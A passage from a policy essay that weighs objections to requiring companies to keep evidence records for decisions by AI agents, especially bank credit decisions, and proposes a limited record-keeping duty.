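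Some US critics want regulators to do more, though not necessarily to require an evidence chain. The advocacy group Better Markets complains that the OCC framework ignores the fair-lending risks when algorithms deny credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach from the federal agencies that left agents out of their guidance.

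The main counterargument is that existing rules are enough or need only small changes. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group, told the US government that it preferred "tactical, common-sense enhancements" to a regulatory overhaul, but it wanted regulators to clarify how their model-risk guidance applied to AI. Six months later, the agencies excluded agents from that guidance, which left banks without the clarification. Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, similarly argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools they can use.

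Another objection is that agents change too quickly for fixed rules. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* gives this as a likely reason for the agencies' exclusion, but says banks must still manage the risk. The objection is persuasive against a law that prescribes particular tests or log formats, but weaker against a duty to keep the data an agent used, the checks anyone ran and their results, because those remain relevant whichever model a company uses.

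Companies can also object that detailed records would expose trade secrets. Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, however, a company can show the evidence to an authority or court without giving all of it to the customer. The ruling also suggests that the record and the explanation should be separate documents, because an auditor may need every step, but the Court held that a description of every step is a poor explanation for the person affected.

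A stronger objection is that the records could become empty paperwork. Certavixx itself warns that compliance can succeed on paper while failing in practice, and this could happen with an evidence chain too. An agent can fill in every field of a record and still draw an unsupported conclusion, as happened in Vispute and Kadam's database example. A duty to keep records would do little unless supervisors also checked a sample of them to see whether the evidence supported the reasons.

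A law could reasonably require companies to keep the evidence they had when they made a decision and to mark what nobody had tested. Requiring proof of every cause before anyone acted would be unworkable, because engineers often have to restore a service before they know why it failed. Under the more limited rule, the engineer in the checkout case could still have acted at 14:28 and recorded the last part of the causal claim as unknown. The rule would be a modest addition for EU financial firms, which already have to document root causes. For other companies, the case for it is strongest where a decision affects someone's job, credit or safety, because that person may need the evidence to challenge the decision.
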